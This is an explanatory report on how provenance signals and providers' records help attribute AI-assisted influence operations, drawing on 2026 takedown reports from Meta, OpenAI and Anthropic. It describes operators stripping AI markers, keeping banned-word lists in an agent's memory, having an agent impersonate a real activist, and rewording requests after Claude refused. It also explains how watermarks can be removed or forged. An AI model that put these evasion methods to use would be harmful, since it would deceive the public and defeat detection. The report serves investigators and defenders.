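# Provenance signals as evidence in detecting AI-driven influence operations

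## Influence operations, provenance signals and what attribution means

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion that hides who is behind it. Governments, political campaigns and commercial firms working for clients all run them. They usually use invented people on social media, websites that imitate local news outlets, and clusters of accounts that praise and repeat one another. In the past few years, AI tools have taken over much of the writing and image-making, and many of these tools leave a trace in the file or in the records of the company that runs them. A provenance signal is any such trace of where a piece of content came from or how it was made. Investigators at social media platforms, AI companies and research groups now have to decide how much these signals prove about the people behind a campaign.

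Platforms enforce their own rules against covert campaigns, and Meta's vocabulary has spread furthest. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or look authentic. An earlier version also required that the network mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has since dropped that clause, so a network can count as CIB without any political aim, although most of the networks Meta publishes under this heading are still attempts to sway opinion. If the operators are in a different country from their audience, Meta calls the case foreign interference.

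The rule against inauthentic behavior does not depend on whether a post is true, because the deception is about who is posting. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) explains that most of what manipulation campaigns share is not provably false and would pass as ordinary political argument if genuine people had posted it.

### Actor, behaviour and content

Analysts commonly break a campaign down into actor, behaviour and content, a framework that François (2019) proposed in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* to guide regulators and companies. Manipulative actors take part knowingly and conceal their identity and purpose. Deceptive behaviour covers the techniques, from bot armies to paid commenters, that make a handful of people look like a crowd. Harmful content is the material itself, such as a doctored picture, hate speech or a fake cure.

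One of François's examples shows how unevenly content, behaviour and actors come to light. On 11 September 2014 a set of Twitter accounts spread news of toxic fumes after a chemical accident in Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the story and its images as a hoax. It became clear only later that the accounts had worked together to simulate a spontaneous local panic, and the platforms and the US government took some years more to confirm that a troll farm in Saint Petersburg had run them. Anyone can look at content, but platforms hold most of the evidence about behaviour and actors, and she calls the gap between what they know and what everyone else knows immense.

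The Carnegie Endowment (2020) published a version of the scheme that adds degree and effect, and Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposed distribution as a fourth element. These additions help measure how far a campaign reached, but the original three elements matter most for tracing one. They also reveal a mismatch, because AI tools leave marks in the content, while platform rules are based on behaviour and attribution is about the actor.

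### What AI does in a campaign

An operator can use AI as a writing aid, asking a chatbot to draft, translate or polish a post and then publishing it by hand. A more ambitious operator builds the model into an automated pipeline, in which software sends the requests and publishes the results while people only set it up and monitor it. An AI agent goes further by taking a series of actions online towards a goal with little human direction. It could choose the topics, write the posts, log in, publish and change its approach when something fails.

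Every coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) network described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mainly covers the first half of the year, used generative AI in some form that Meta could identify. This ranged from a single profile photo to automated production of text, images and video. One commercial operation had connected an AI company's model to clusters of fake accounts, which then wrote relevant comments under the operation's own posts. Meta sees such cases as a shift from using AI as a tool for making content to using it as infrastructure. It had not yet seen hostile groups use AI agents extensively at scale.

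AI can help with planning well short of that point. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. Drafting a plan on request is still help with writing, even when the document is strategic. DiResta also cautions that it is still unclear whether the larger and better campaigns AI makes possible change public opinion.

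Each use of AI leaves different evidence. A person working with a chatbot leaves a conversation, which often includes the reasons for a request. A pipeline leaves long runs of near-identical automated requests. With an agent, investigators must also establish which system acted and under whose authority, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in *International AI Safety Report*.

### Three kinds of provenance signal

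A content credential is cryptographically signed metadata about a file's origin and edits. It follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of technology and media companies. The signed record inside the credential is called the manifest. *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, compares the credential to a nutrition label on food. The credential shows what went into a file and who vouches for that information, but the metadata alone cannot establish whether a picture is true. Adding a credential is generally voluntary, and people leave it out for legitimate reasons such as privacy, so the NSA warns against treating a file as less trustworthy merely because it has none.

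An invisible watermark is a pattern in the content itself that people cannot notice but a matching detector can find. In a picture the pattern is in the pixels, and in a recording it is in the sound wave. In text it is a statistical bias in the model's word choices, which a detector holding the key can measure over a long passage but not from a single word. A watermark stays with the content where a label might be lost, but Bengio and colleagues note that relatively simple processing can remove or degrade it, and that attackers can forge it.

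Provider records are the prompts, outputs, sign-up details and payment data that an AI company holds about its users. They can link anonymous content to the account that produced it, along with earlier drafts and payment details. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation whose users had asked ChatGPT for social media posts, code to automate logins, and help polishing their own work reports, which disclosed how they tried to avoid detection. Such records can also prompt investigations elsewhere. Meta found one of the networks described in its 2026 report after reviewing information from OpenAI. Outsiders can seldom inspect the records and mostly have to rely on the company's account of them.

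Public debate often blurs these mechanisms. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, analysed 49 legislative and policy documents from the United States and the European Union and found that they used the terms inconsistently. In wider discussion, "AI watermarking" can mean a visible logo, a hidden pattern, a metadata tag or a program that guesses from style whether a machine wrote something. The last of these is not a provenance signal, because nobody placed a mark or kept a record. The term "AI-generated" is just as broad. Fábrega and colleagues apply it to any media that contains a direct portion of a generative tool's output, which would include a genuine photograph with one corner filled in by such a tool.

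None of the three signals is certain to exist. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its maker's control, and an operator who does so on a private computer creates no provider records and need not mark the output. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that within a year hostile groups would run their models locally and the visibility OpenAI's reports gave would disappear. A year later OpenAI was still publishing cases from its own records, so the prediction was at least too sweeping. It is harder to tell how many operators had already left, because those who leave no longer appear in such reports. Those who stay may also divide their work among providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, in which case each provider has records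 of only part of the operation.

### Levels of attribution

Attribution is a supported finding about who is responsible, at a stated level. Without the level, "we traced it" could refer to the AI tool that made the content (the generator), the customer who requested the content, the accounts that spread it, the person or group that ran the campaign (the operator), or whoever commissioned the campaign (the sponsor).

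An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Nine days before a regional election, an account in the name of Marta, a nurse, posts a picture of a hospital corridor crowded with beds, with text blaming the health minister. Marta does not exist, and a marketing firm runs the account and sixty others for a rival party. An investigator knows none of this at the start.

| Level | Finding about the post | Evidence that could support it |
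|---|---|---|
| Content | An AI tool made the picture | A content credential still attached to the file, or a watermark that a detector finds |
| Generator | One particular company's image tool made it | The signer and tool named in the credential, or a match with that company's own watermark |
| Customer account | One particular customer of that company requested it | The company's records of prompts and outputs |
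| Network | Marta's account and the sixty others belong together | Provider records, if one customer wrote for all of them; the platform's login and posting data |
| Operator | Staff of the marketing firm ran the accounts | Sign-up and payment data, checked against evidence from outside the AI company |
| Sponsor | The rival party commissioned the campaign | Contracts, invoices or leaked messages; now and then a prompt that mentions the client |

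The finding about content does not identify who was responsible, so it is not yet an attribution. A credential or watermark in the file can usually identify the generator at most, not the customer who used it. If the platform has stripped the credential and no detector finds a watermark, the investigator has learnt very little, because a real photograph, an unmarked AI picture and a marked one that lost its mark would all give the same result.

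Each further level needs its own evidence, and it is easy to skip one. Even if the AI company finds the customer who requested the corridor picture, that customer might be a stranger who made it as a joke, and the marketing firm might have copied it from a forum. Coincidence becomes hard to believe only if the records show that the same customer repeatedly requested pictures a few minutes before Marta or one of the other sixty accounts posted them. A text watermark on the posts of all sixty-one accounts would be much weaker evidence of a link, because it would show only that they had used the same model, which millions of unconnected people may also use.

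Identifying an operation's sponsor is often the hardest step, because the operators may be contractors. Meta traced one network in 2026 to freelancers who were probably working for individuals in Russia, and judged another to be a business serving several clients, whom it did not name. According to *Old Meets New in Online Influence*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), CSET's Josh Goldstein considers Meta's attributions among the strongest in the field. He thinks the effort is worthwhile because the public should know when politicians or marketing firms take part in public debate deceptively.

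### What "made with AI" does not establish

A real nurse could have used the same image tool to illustrate a true complaint about a real corridor, and her picture would carry the same mark as Marta's. Meta's finding that every network it described used AI doesn't help much either. An investigator looking at a marked post needs to know what share of AI users are covert, and Meta's figure covers only covert networks.

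The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If 90% of the posts from covert networks in a feed carry an AI mark, and 30% of the honest posts do, the ratio is three. If one post in a thousand is covert, a marked post still has only about a three in a thousand chance of being covert. A customer history that matches the posts of sixty-one supposedly unrelated people is far stronger evidence, since honest users would almost never produce such a match.

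Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that disinformation depends on the intention to deceive, which can't be inferred from how the content was produced. People can invent harmful lies unaided, and a model can help to produce accurate health advice. A watermark encodes only which model the content came from. Once a platform turns it into a visible "AI-generated" label, audiences may read the label as a judgment about whether the content is true. This can make people suspicious of honest users and too trusting of anything without a label. The label is also a poor measure of how much a machine contributed, since a lightly edited AI draft may still trigger a text detector while a heavily rewritten one passes as human. Such a label would misdescribe Germani and Spitale's own paper, which they drafted and revised with AI assistance.

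They concede that watermarks suit the detection of bot networks and high-volume automated content, which is close to what an investigator of influence operations wants them for. Their objection therefore applies mainly to labels for the public and does little to undermine the use of watermarks as investigative leads. They would prefer a short statement from the author explaining how AI helped and who checked the result. That remedy is of limited use here because it depends on the author's willingness to tell the truth, which the people running Marta lack.

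People can also use marks to deceive. Germani and Spitale point out that someone could forge a watermark to discredit an authentic text or recording. A forged mark from a tool that people associate with a particular country could also serve as a false flag, meaning evidence planted to make someone else appear responsible. Leaving marks out can be just as useful to a deceiver. If the marketing firm made Marta's picture with an open-weight model, the picture might carry no mark. An audience that had learnt to look for labels could then find it more convincing than the real nurse's photograph, which was labelled because she had used AI to brighten it.

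## How recent AI-assisted campaigns were exposed

Companies describe the covert campaigns they have removed in takedown reports. If content credentials and watermarks already help investigators expose influence operations, these reports should contain the evidence. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic published five between June and October 2026. Neither Meta nor Anthropic credits a credential or watermark with helping to expose a campaign. OpenAI credits none in its June and August reports, and a detailed press account of its October report mentions none.

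In June OpenAI described two campaigns, probably Chinese, that posted about American technology policy. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, concerns a sham research institute. Meta published its report the same month. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes nine influence operations, each labelled with a number beginning GTG, for Generative Threat Group. In October OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers a Russian operation, Dark Clark, and an Iranian one, Bogus Bylines. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) gives a detailed account of both.

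| Campaign | First lead | What tied its parts together | What pointed to the operator | Credential or watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that Meta removed | Mostly Meta's own monitoring and investigations | Behaviour, technical indicators, network analysis | Varied: some firms named, elsewhere only "individuals in Russia" | None credited |
| Data Center Bandwagon (China) | Not disclosed | ChatGPT output that appeared on X | Chinese prompts and uploaded work reports; company not named | None credited |
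| Tech and Tariffs (China) | Not disclosed | ChatGPT output on X; accounts that reposted one another | Police-style vocabulary in prompts; institution not established | None credited |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | AI-generated social media posts | Posts that promoted one website | Russian prompts; operators not named | None credited |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Not given in Johnson's account | Internal reports written with ChatGPT | Discussion of wages, hiring and firing; agency not named | None in Johnson's account |
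| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Not given in Johnson's account | Invented journalists' bylines | Resemblance to a for-hire firm; operator not named | None in Johnson's account |
| GTG-54002 (France) | Anthropic's regional investigations | Shared deployment identifier; near-identical articles within three minutes | Traced to LKM Company, an advertising agency | None credited |
| GTG-84005 (Turkey, aimed at Malaysia) | Anthropic's internal detection | Account-management software built with Claude | "Clear links" to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology firm | None credited |
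| GTG-04001 (Russia, in the Central African Republic) | Tip from an outside research group | One Claude account that supplied a radio station | Outside confirmation of identities; link to the Russian organisation Politology | None credited |

### Where the first lead came from

An AI company can detect a campaign before its operators publish any content, because they use chatbots to plan the campaign, pick targets and draft posts. Anthropic trains its systems to recognise the signals these tasks produce, and seven of its nine cases began with its own detection or investigations.

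The other two began with tips. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its service, and Anthropic found an account producing tweets praising Kenya's energy minister in batches of exactly fifty. GTG-04001 began with INPACT, a research group whose project All Eyes on Wagner tracks the Russian mercenary company. The project had shown that Wagner created and funded Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic, in 2017. Anthropic found that a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, was using Claude to produce the station's daily political content. Most of it read like the work of a local journalist, so the text alone was weak evidence. INPACT also independently confirmed who the people involved were.

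OpenAI's August case is the only one that the company says began with AI-generated content. Investigators were looking at social media posts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. The posts led them to a website that OpenAI's models had not written. They checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from other publications, some with the wrong author credited. The site attributed an article on migration from the Migration Policy Institute, a real research body, to an Australian professor of food science. It also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia.

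OpenAI does not explain how it recognised the original posts as AI-generated. The operators had written them with ChatGPT, so the company could have identified them from its own records, without any mark in the text.

Ordinary checks could expose the institute's false claims. One listed author learned that the site was using her name only when Fortune (2026) contacted her. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed. Archived copies showed that the site went up in February 2025 and published nothing until that October. The institute rejected the charge that it was not a legitimate think tank.

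OpenAI passed its information to Meta, which found seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. Some posed as fictitious analysts and former officials, each with an AI-generated profile photo and AI-generated videos of the same face talking to the camera. Meta says in general terms that it identified its networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. For the Burke network, these methods can explain only the later stages of identification, because the lead came from OpenAI.

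### What tied the accounts together

Meta relies on signals in how accounts and Pages behave, which do not depend on how well a post is written. The operators of a Russian network aimed at Hungary's election set up Facebook Pages months in advance, filled some of them with legitimate news, and renamed all the Pages at the same moment just before the campaign began. In a network that Meta linked to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, a cluster of accounts posted identical text in very quick succession. Real local newspapers and readers seldom act in unison like this.

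The same sort of evidence can link whole campaigns. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations company, and its partners run Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert campaign. Meta found that Doppelganger and a newer network, which it attributed to the state-linked organisation ANO Dialog, had outsourced work to the same contractor. The two also used similar chains of web redirects.

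Meta concludes from cases like these that behavioural detection remains effective against AI-enabled influence operations. The conclusion is sound and valuable for the networks it caught, since all of them used AI and were exposed despite their better prose. But an operation that successfully hid its shared behaviour would not appear in the report, so the cases provide little evidence about the networks Meta missed and cannot yield a detection rate. Some operators are trying to hide this behaviour. One Iranian network used proxy addresses and clean devices to minimise the infrastructure its accounts shared, and another kept separate staff and devices for each of its brands. Meta expects the advantage of behavioural detection to narrow as AI agents improve.

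GTG-54002 provides the clearest link found outside the platforms in any of the cases. The operation consisted of about 70 invented news websites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the stories. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The sites had different names, audiences and political leanings, and looked like the work of separate newsrooms. But Anthropic found the same deployment identifier behind them all, showing that they ran from a single installation of software on a hosting service, and could tie it to one account.

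A common deployment implies common control, whereas shared hosting would have been weaker evidence because thousands of unrelated sites may use one company's servers. Timing supported the finding. The domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and on 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

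GTG-84005's tools revealed its structure. Its operators used Claude's coding assistant to build dashboards that managed roughly a thousand fake X accounts. The software made each account look established before use, regularly renewed its cookies and internet addresses, and let users set how many artificial views a target should receive. Anthropic used the indicators it recovered to map the rest of the operation, which included a news site called Malaysia Pulse and voter-targeting data for all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies.

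In its June cases, OpenAI combined its own records with evidence of behaviour on X. Its investigators found comments and images on X that the banned ChatGPT accounts had generated, which linked the prompts to the public accounts. They also looked at another set of X accounts, which had falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their owners' data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company could not identify them from its records. However, OpenAI saw them reposting and amplifying the accounts in the Tech and Tariffs campaign. Once, members of both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. Every account that quoted it looked inauthentic, was created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X later suspended them all, apparently without prompting from OpenAI.

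That evidence supports OpenAI's assessment of "likely part of the same network". One Tech and Tariffs account had also shared images of the Philippine president that appeared in an earlier Chinese operation. Accounts can copy each other's pictures, and OpenAI judged the match insufficient to establish a connection.

### What pointed to the operator

Operators often told the chatbot who they were. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the people behind three Iranian operations used VPNs to hide their locations and verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. They then repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and roles. Their documents carried official footers, and public sources confirmed the positions of several people. Anthropic could name three state propaganda bodies, including the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of the culture ministry.

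Internal documents also helped investigators attribute other campaigns. One person's files for a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood included a master document that named senior United Arab Emirates officials as its intended readers, and Anthropic linked the operation to UAE officials with high confidence. In OpenAI's Data Center Bandwagon case, users asked for comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills and uploaded reports on their own methods. OpenAI concluded that the users probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. It did not name the company.

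The Dark Clark operation ran the Social Research Center, which Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes as a supposed research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its public leader, Mia Clark, was invented. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the accounts appear to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for unnamed superiors, which discussed pay scales and decisions to hire and fire. OpenAI judged it likely that the Russian group controlled the centre, since a contractor or an onlooker would have little reason to make such decisions. The centre's staff in Latin America apparently did not know who they were working for.

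The evidence did not establish which agency was responsible. Johnson reports that the operators asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They might have done so because they belonged to it, competed with it or hoped for its business, and OpenAI made no formal attribution. A month earlier, Anthropic had linked the user behind GTG-04001 to the same organisation. Anthropic had better evidence, with a named radio station that had a documented Wagner history and outside researchers who could confirm identities. The two operations also had similar office routines. The user in Bangui had Claude draft contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score staff articles and recommend whom to dismiss. The similarity is suggestive, but any organisation with employees might ask a chatbot for help with personnel.

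Language was weaker evidence. The Burke operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any sign of it from the English output, but an article on their website called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the obvious explanation is machine translation from one of them. The word narrows down the author's language but does not establish their nationality or employer. OpenAI also found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia.

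OpenAI's attribution of the Tech and Tariffs campaign also relied on vocabulary. The users asked for assessments of protests, petitioners and incidents involving police, using terms typical of China's public security system. One user called their own accounts a "water army", a common Chinese expression for paid or coordinated commenters. OpenAI inferred that the users were serving the interests of the Chinese Communist Party but could not establish which institution employed them.

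Investigations of commercial operations tend to identify the firm but not its customers. Anthropic identified LKM Company but did not learn who had paid for the articles. The network carried 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo, usually in line with its government's position, so the customer may have had a stake in the conflict. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work. It also reported "clear links" between the Malaysian platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri but did not describe them, so outsiders can check less than in the French case. Someone had asked the platform for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, but the request could have come from a supporter, a contractor eager to impress, or the prime minister's own office.

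### Watermarks, credentials and metadata in the reports

Meta's report, OpenAI's June and August reports, and Anthropic's chapter on influence operations do not contain the words "watermark", "SynthID" (Google's invisible watermark) or "C2PA". "Metadata" appears once, in Anthropic's list of ways operators covered their tracks, where Anthropic writes that they "removed metadata and codenames before delivery".

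Anthropic does not specify what the metadata was. Its mention alongside codenames suggests that the files were documents being prepared for a client, and the file properties might reveal an author or project. The metadata could also include content credentials, but nothing in the chapter confirms that. In either case, some operators already clean their files, so investigators should expect to lose any removable metadata.

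The same list includes requests that Claude "strip the marks of automated text". These marks are habits of style that a reader might notice, such as formatting typical of chatbots, not statistical watermarks. The user in Bangui pressed the model to drop its usual formatting so that the news would not look machine-written. In the Kenyan case, the operator supplied draft tweets and asked for more human-sounding versions. An Iranian opposition operation, GTG-84006, went further and kept lists of banned words in its AI agent's permanent instructions. An investigator who goes by a feeling that a text "sounds like AI" is therefore relying on the feature that operators try hardest to remove.

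Meta comes closest to discussing provenance signals when it says that AI-generated video was still distinguishable through "forensic analysis" in most of the cases it reviewed. This phrase usually means looking for flaws and traces left by the generating process, and Meta gives no sign that it means a deliberately placed mark. Meta also does not explain how it established that every network used generative AI. Marks may have helped, but if so, they supported a finding about content, while Meta based its case for removal on false identities and coordination.

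One network in Meta's report used more than 500,000 accounts and Pages to run a gift-card scam with AI-generated pictures. The operators put coded strings in their posts, which Meta believes tracked the campaign's performance, much as advertisers track theirs. The network was a fraud, not an influence operation, but the example is useful to investigators because an operator's own tracking codes may link posts more directly than a label that identifies the image tool.

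The companies' reports do not mention watermarks partly because the companies had better evidence. OpenAI can search its records for an image and find the account that requested it. A watermark would show only that an OpenAI tool had made the image, which the company would then already know. Meta can see logins and devices. Watermarks should matter most to people who have no such records, such as journalists or the researchers at INPACT, and these reports are not about their methods. The omission is also weak evidence about whether watermarks were present. None of the companies describes testing for them and finding none, so readers cannot tell whether they were missing, nobody looked for them, or the company preferred not to discuss them.

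Also, much of the material was not AI-generated. Most of the Burke articles that OpenAI checked were copied. In Dark Clark, the recruited staff appear to have written most of the centre's published work themselves. Even if every AI output had carried a mark that could not be removed, the marks would have flagged the promotional posts around these institutions but not most of their published research.

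The exception is fabricated media that reaches the public. Dark Clark's operators spread a false recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026 they released another, in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim. If the tool used to make such a recording had added a watermark, a newsroom with the detector could have identified it as synthetic within minutes. Johnson mentions no watermark test in either case.

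### How much the campaigns ran by themselves

People chose the cause, audience and message in the campaigns these companies describe, but how much work they left to software varied widely.

Some of the campaigns were more manual. The Kenyan operator gave Claude topics, talking points and hashtags to turn into finished posts. Four people working for Russian state media used it as an extra editor in their newsrooms. The Data Center Bandwagon users mostly made individual requests but also asked for code to manage several platforms at once.

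GTG-54002 worked more like a factory, with software that sent Claude standard requests fixing the format, length and number of internal links, then published the results. Some requests took a single news story and slanted it in opposite political directions for different audiences. Anthropic describes a smaller operation in Bangladesh, GTG-54006, as semi-autonomous. One person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and ran a program called "fake_news_3.py". Each run produced 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts in support of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Further steps turned the stories into video, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube well in advance. Such a campaign can run for weeks without any action from its operator, but it only repeats a programmed routine.

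GTG-84006 came closest to handing its work to an AI agent. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. The operators shared an agent platform they called Viktor, whose long-term memory files held approved sources, banned words and advice on avoiding detection. Viktor could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The operators had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it in Persian that it was now that man, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts through a clone of his account.

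As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. People ran the organisation behind it. A committee approved content, correctors passed it to managers, and users often wrote "per our contract". Anthropic considers central direction likely but could not verify how far it extended. These routines helped investigators because the same playbook appeared in every workspace, even though the accounts shared no infrastructure. An agent working without a shared playbook would have left them less to compare.

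### How far the campaigns reached

Companies usually rate reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-category Brookings Institution framework that measures whether a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI placed Tech and Tariffs in Category One, where activity stays on one platform and does not break out. Category Two includes campaigns that use several platforms without reaching genuine communities, such as GTG-54002 and the Malaysian platform. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three, which requires several platforms and some sign of a real audience. The institute's own accounts had few followers, but related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 each.

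Higher categories involve established media or public consequences. Anthropic assigned Category Four to GTG-04001 because a radio station broadcast its material daily and local news outlets carried it. OpenAI gave the same rating to Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles by at least seven invented journalists with roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Dark Clark received a five after fact-checkers and governments had responded to its fabrications. Johnson notes that few of OpenAI's cases had previously rated above one or two.

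The ratings are useful within one company's reports but less reliable when compared between companies. OpenAI's description of Category Three includes signs of a breakout to authentic audiences. Anthropic gave the same rating to the Bangladeshi operation because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, though it said it had no evidence of a wider audience. Many Iranian articles in Bogus Bylines drew few comments or reactions despite the operation's Category Four rating. Publication by a real outlet shows that an editor accepted a story, but not that many people read it or changed their minds.

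OpenAI compared the methods used in the October campaigns and found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, NPR reports. If that holds more widely, the most successful operations will often reach readers through a news outlet's website, where neither the original file nor the account that posted it is visible.

Operators' own claims of success deserve particular caution because their internal reports go to managers or clients who want good news. The Malaysian dashboard recorded engagement in the millions for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figure because the operators' own tools had produced it. These documents can still be excellent evidence of who was giving orders.

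### What the companies can and cannot see

An AI company sees a campaign being built but loses sight of it when the text leaves the chatbot, so Anthropic depends on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting to find out what happened next. A platform sees the accounts once they are posting but may know little about the plan behind them. Each report reflects its author's position. Anthropic found that most of the content it traced attracted little or no genuine engagement, but it had sometimes banned the operators before they could gather an audience, so the low reach in its cases is partly a result of how early it intervened.

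Anthropic also selected its cases, describing them as the most notable and novel it has identified, so counting the autonomous ones would not show how common autonomy is. Detection is also more likely to catch operators who reveal themselves. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website. Uploading a staff report about evading Facebook's detection takes a user out of that zone at once, but another user who only asks for translations for the same campaign may stay in it indefinitely.

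Operators who split their work among providers narrow each company's view further. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian campaign whose operators used ChatGPT but also made videos with other companies' tools. The Bangladeshi operator asked Claude for at least 1,500 image prompts. Claude could not generate images, so Anthropic presumes that the pictures came from other companies' models. Those pictures were the part of the operation most likely to carry an image watermark, and Anthropic had no record of how they were made.

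The companies also have interests in these stories. OpenAI devoted its June report to two campaigns that it says gained little authentic engagement. One attacked the data centres its business depends on, and the other was connected to false claims about its own product. These interests may help explain why such small campaigns received a full report, but they do not make the findings wrong, and OpenAI published its assessment that the campaigns had little impact alongside them. Anthropic makes a point of mentioning occasions when Claude refused a request, but in the Malaysian case it also reports that the operators then negotiated milder wording and carried on.

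Readers can check only some of this evidence. Meta publishes technical indicators from its cases in a public repository, and Anthropic lists domains and accounts, so other researchers can examine whether a set of websites belongs together. Only the AI company can look up the prompts. A case with two independent sources, such as GTG-04001 or the Burke Institute, is therefore stronger than one in which a single company supplies the lead, the link and the name.

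It is unclear why some operators use a monitored service. OpenAI found it ironic that Chinese operators had used American AI to attack American AI, and could not determine why they had done so. The choice is more puzzling because the Chinese strategy OpenAI had described in February favoured open-weight models running on local machines.

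## Which AI tools mark their output, and which marks survive posting

An investigator outside the AI companies usually works from a copy of a post that one or more online services have already processed. A detector can find a mark in that copy only if the tool that made the content added one and the mark survived posting. Both conditions depend on the date, because companies extended marking quickly during 2026 and platforms keep changing how they handle marks.

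### What the major providers mark

Images are the best-covered medium. OpenAI has attached content credentials to its images since 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, which lets other software call its models. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), uploads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can destroy a credential, but a watermark is more likely to survive them. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July.

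Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, checked whether files made with AI tools carry the marks that companies promise. On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular tools to make 17 photorealistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files contained a machine-readable signal, and the other two, from the company Luma, had only a visible logo. The table below combines their findings with the companies' own statements and a guide to public detectors by the broadcasters' association EBU (2026).

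| Medium | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Credential; SynthID since May 2026 | Credential; SynthID | Credential on supported files | Metadata tag; Content Seal, Meta's own watermark | Adobe, Grok: credential. CapCut: credential and logo. Runway: credential and SynthID. Kling: metadata tag and logo. Luma: logo only |
| Video | Credential on a Sora 2 file; no SynthID found | Credential; SynthID; logo | Makes none | Public checker accepts video | Adobe, Grok: credential. CapCut: credential and logo. Kling, HappyHorse: metadata tag and logo. Luma: logo only |
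| Audio | SynthID since July 2026 | SynthID | Makes none | Public checker accepts audio | ElevenLabs: adopting SynthID |
| Text | Watermark for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, announced October 2026; optional in the API | SynthID in Gemini | Watermark worldwide on supported models | Unclear | Open-weight models: none unless the person running the model adds it |

SynthID no longer points to a single company. When Rijsbosch and colleagues gave their files to Gemini in September, it also found SynthID in pictures from OpenAI and Runway, although EBU describes Google's detector as limited to content from Google's own tools. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in May that the voice-generation company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet firm Kakao were also adopting it. An investigator who gets a match from Gemini should therefore also run OpenAI's checker before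 naming a generator.

Files do not always carry the marks that companies announce. InfoQ (2026) lists C2PA metadata among Meta's marks, but the picture that Rijsbosch and colleagues made with Meta AI had only an unsigned metadata tag, which anyone can edit or delete. A product's marks can also change within a year. When The Washington Post published *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), the version of OpenAI's video generator Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor a credential. Eleven months later, the Sora file that Rijsbosch and colleagues made on OpenAI's developer site did have a credential.

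Text marking is newer and patchier. In August 2026 Anthropic said that future Claude models would mark all the text they generate, using a version of Google's SynthID method. The company applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking to one region (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). By early December it had added marking to many older models, and *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 that support it. For six of the older ones, the watermark may be missing if the user changes the settings that control how random the word choices are. Software that calls Claude through its API can change these settings with one line of code.

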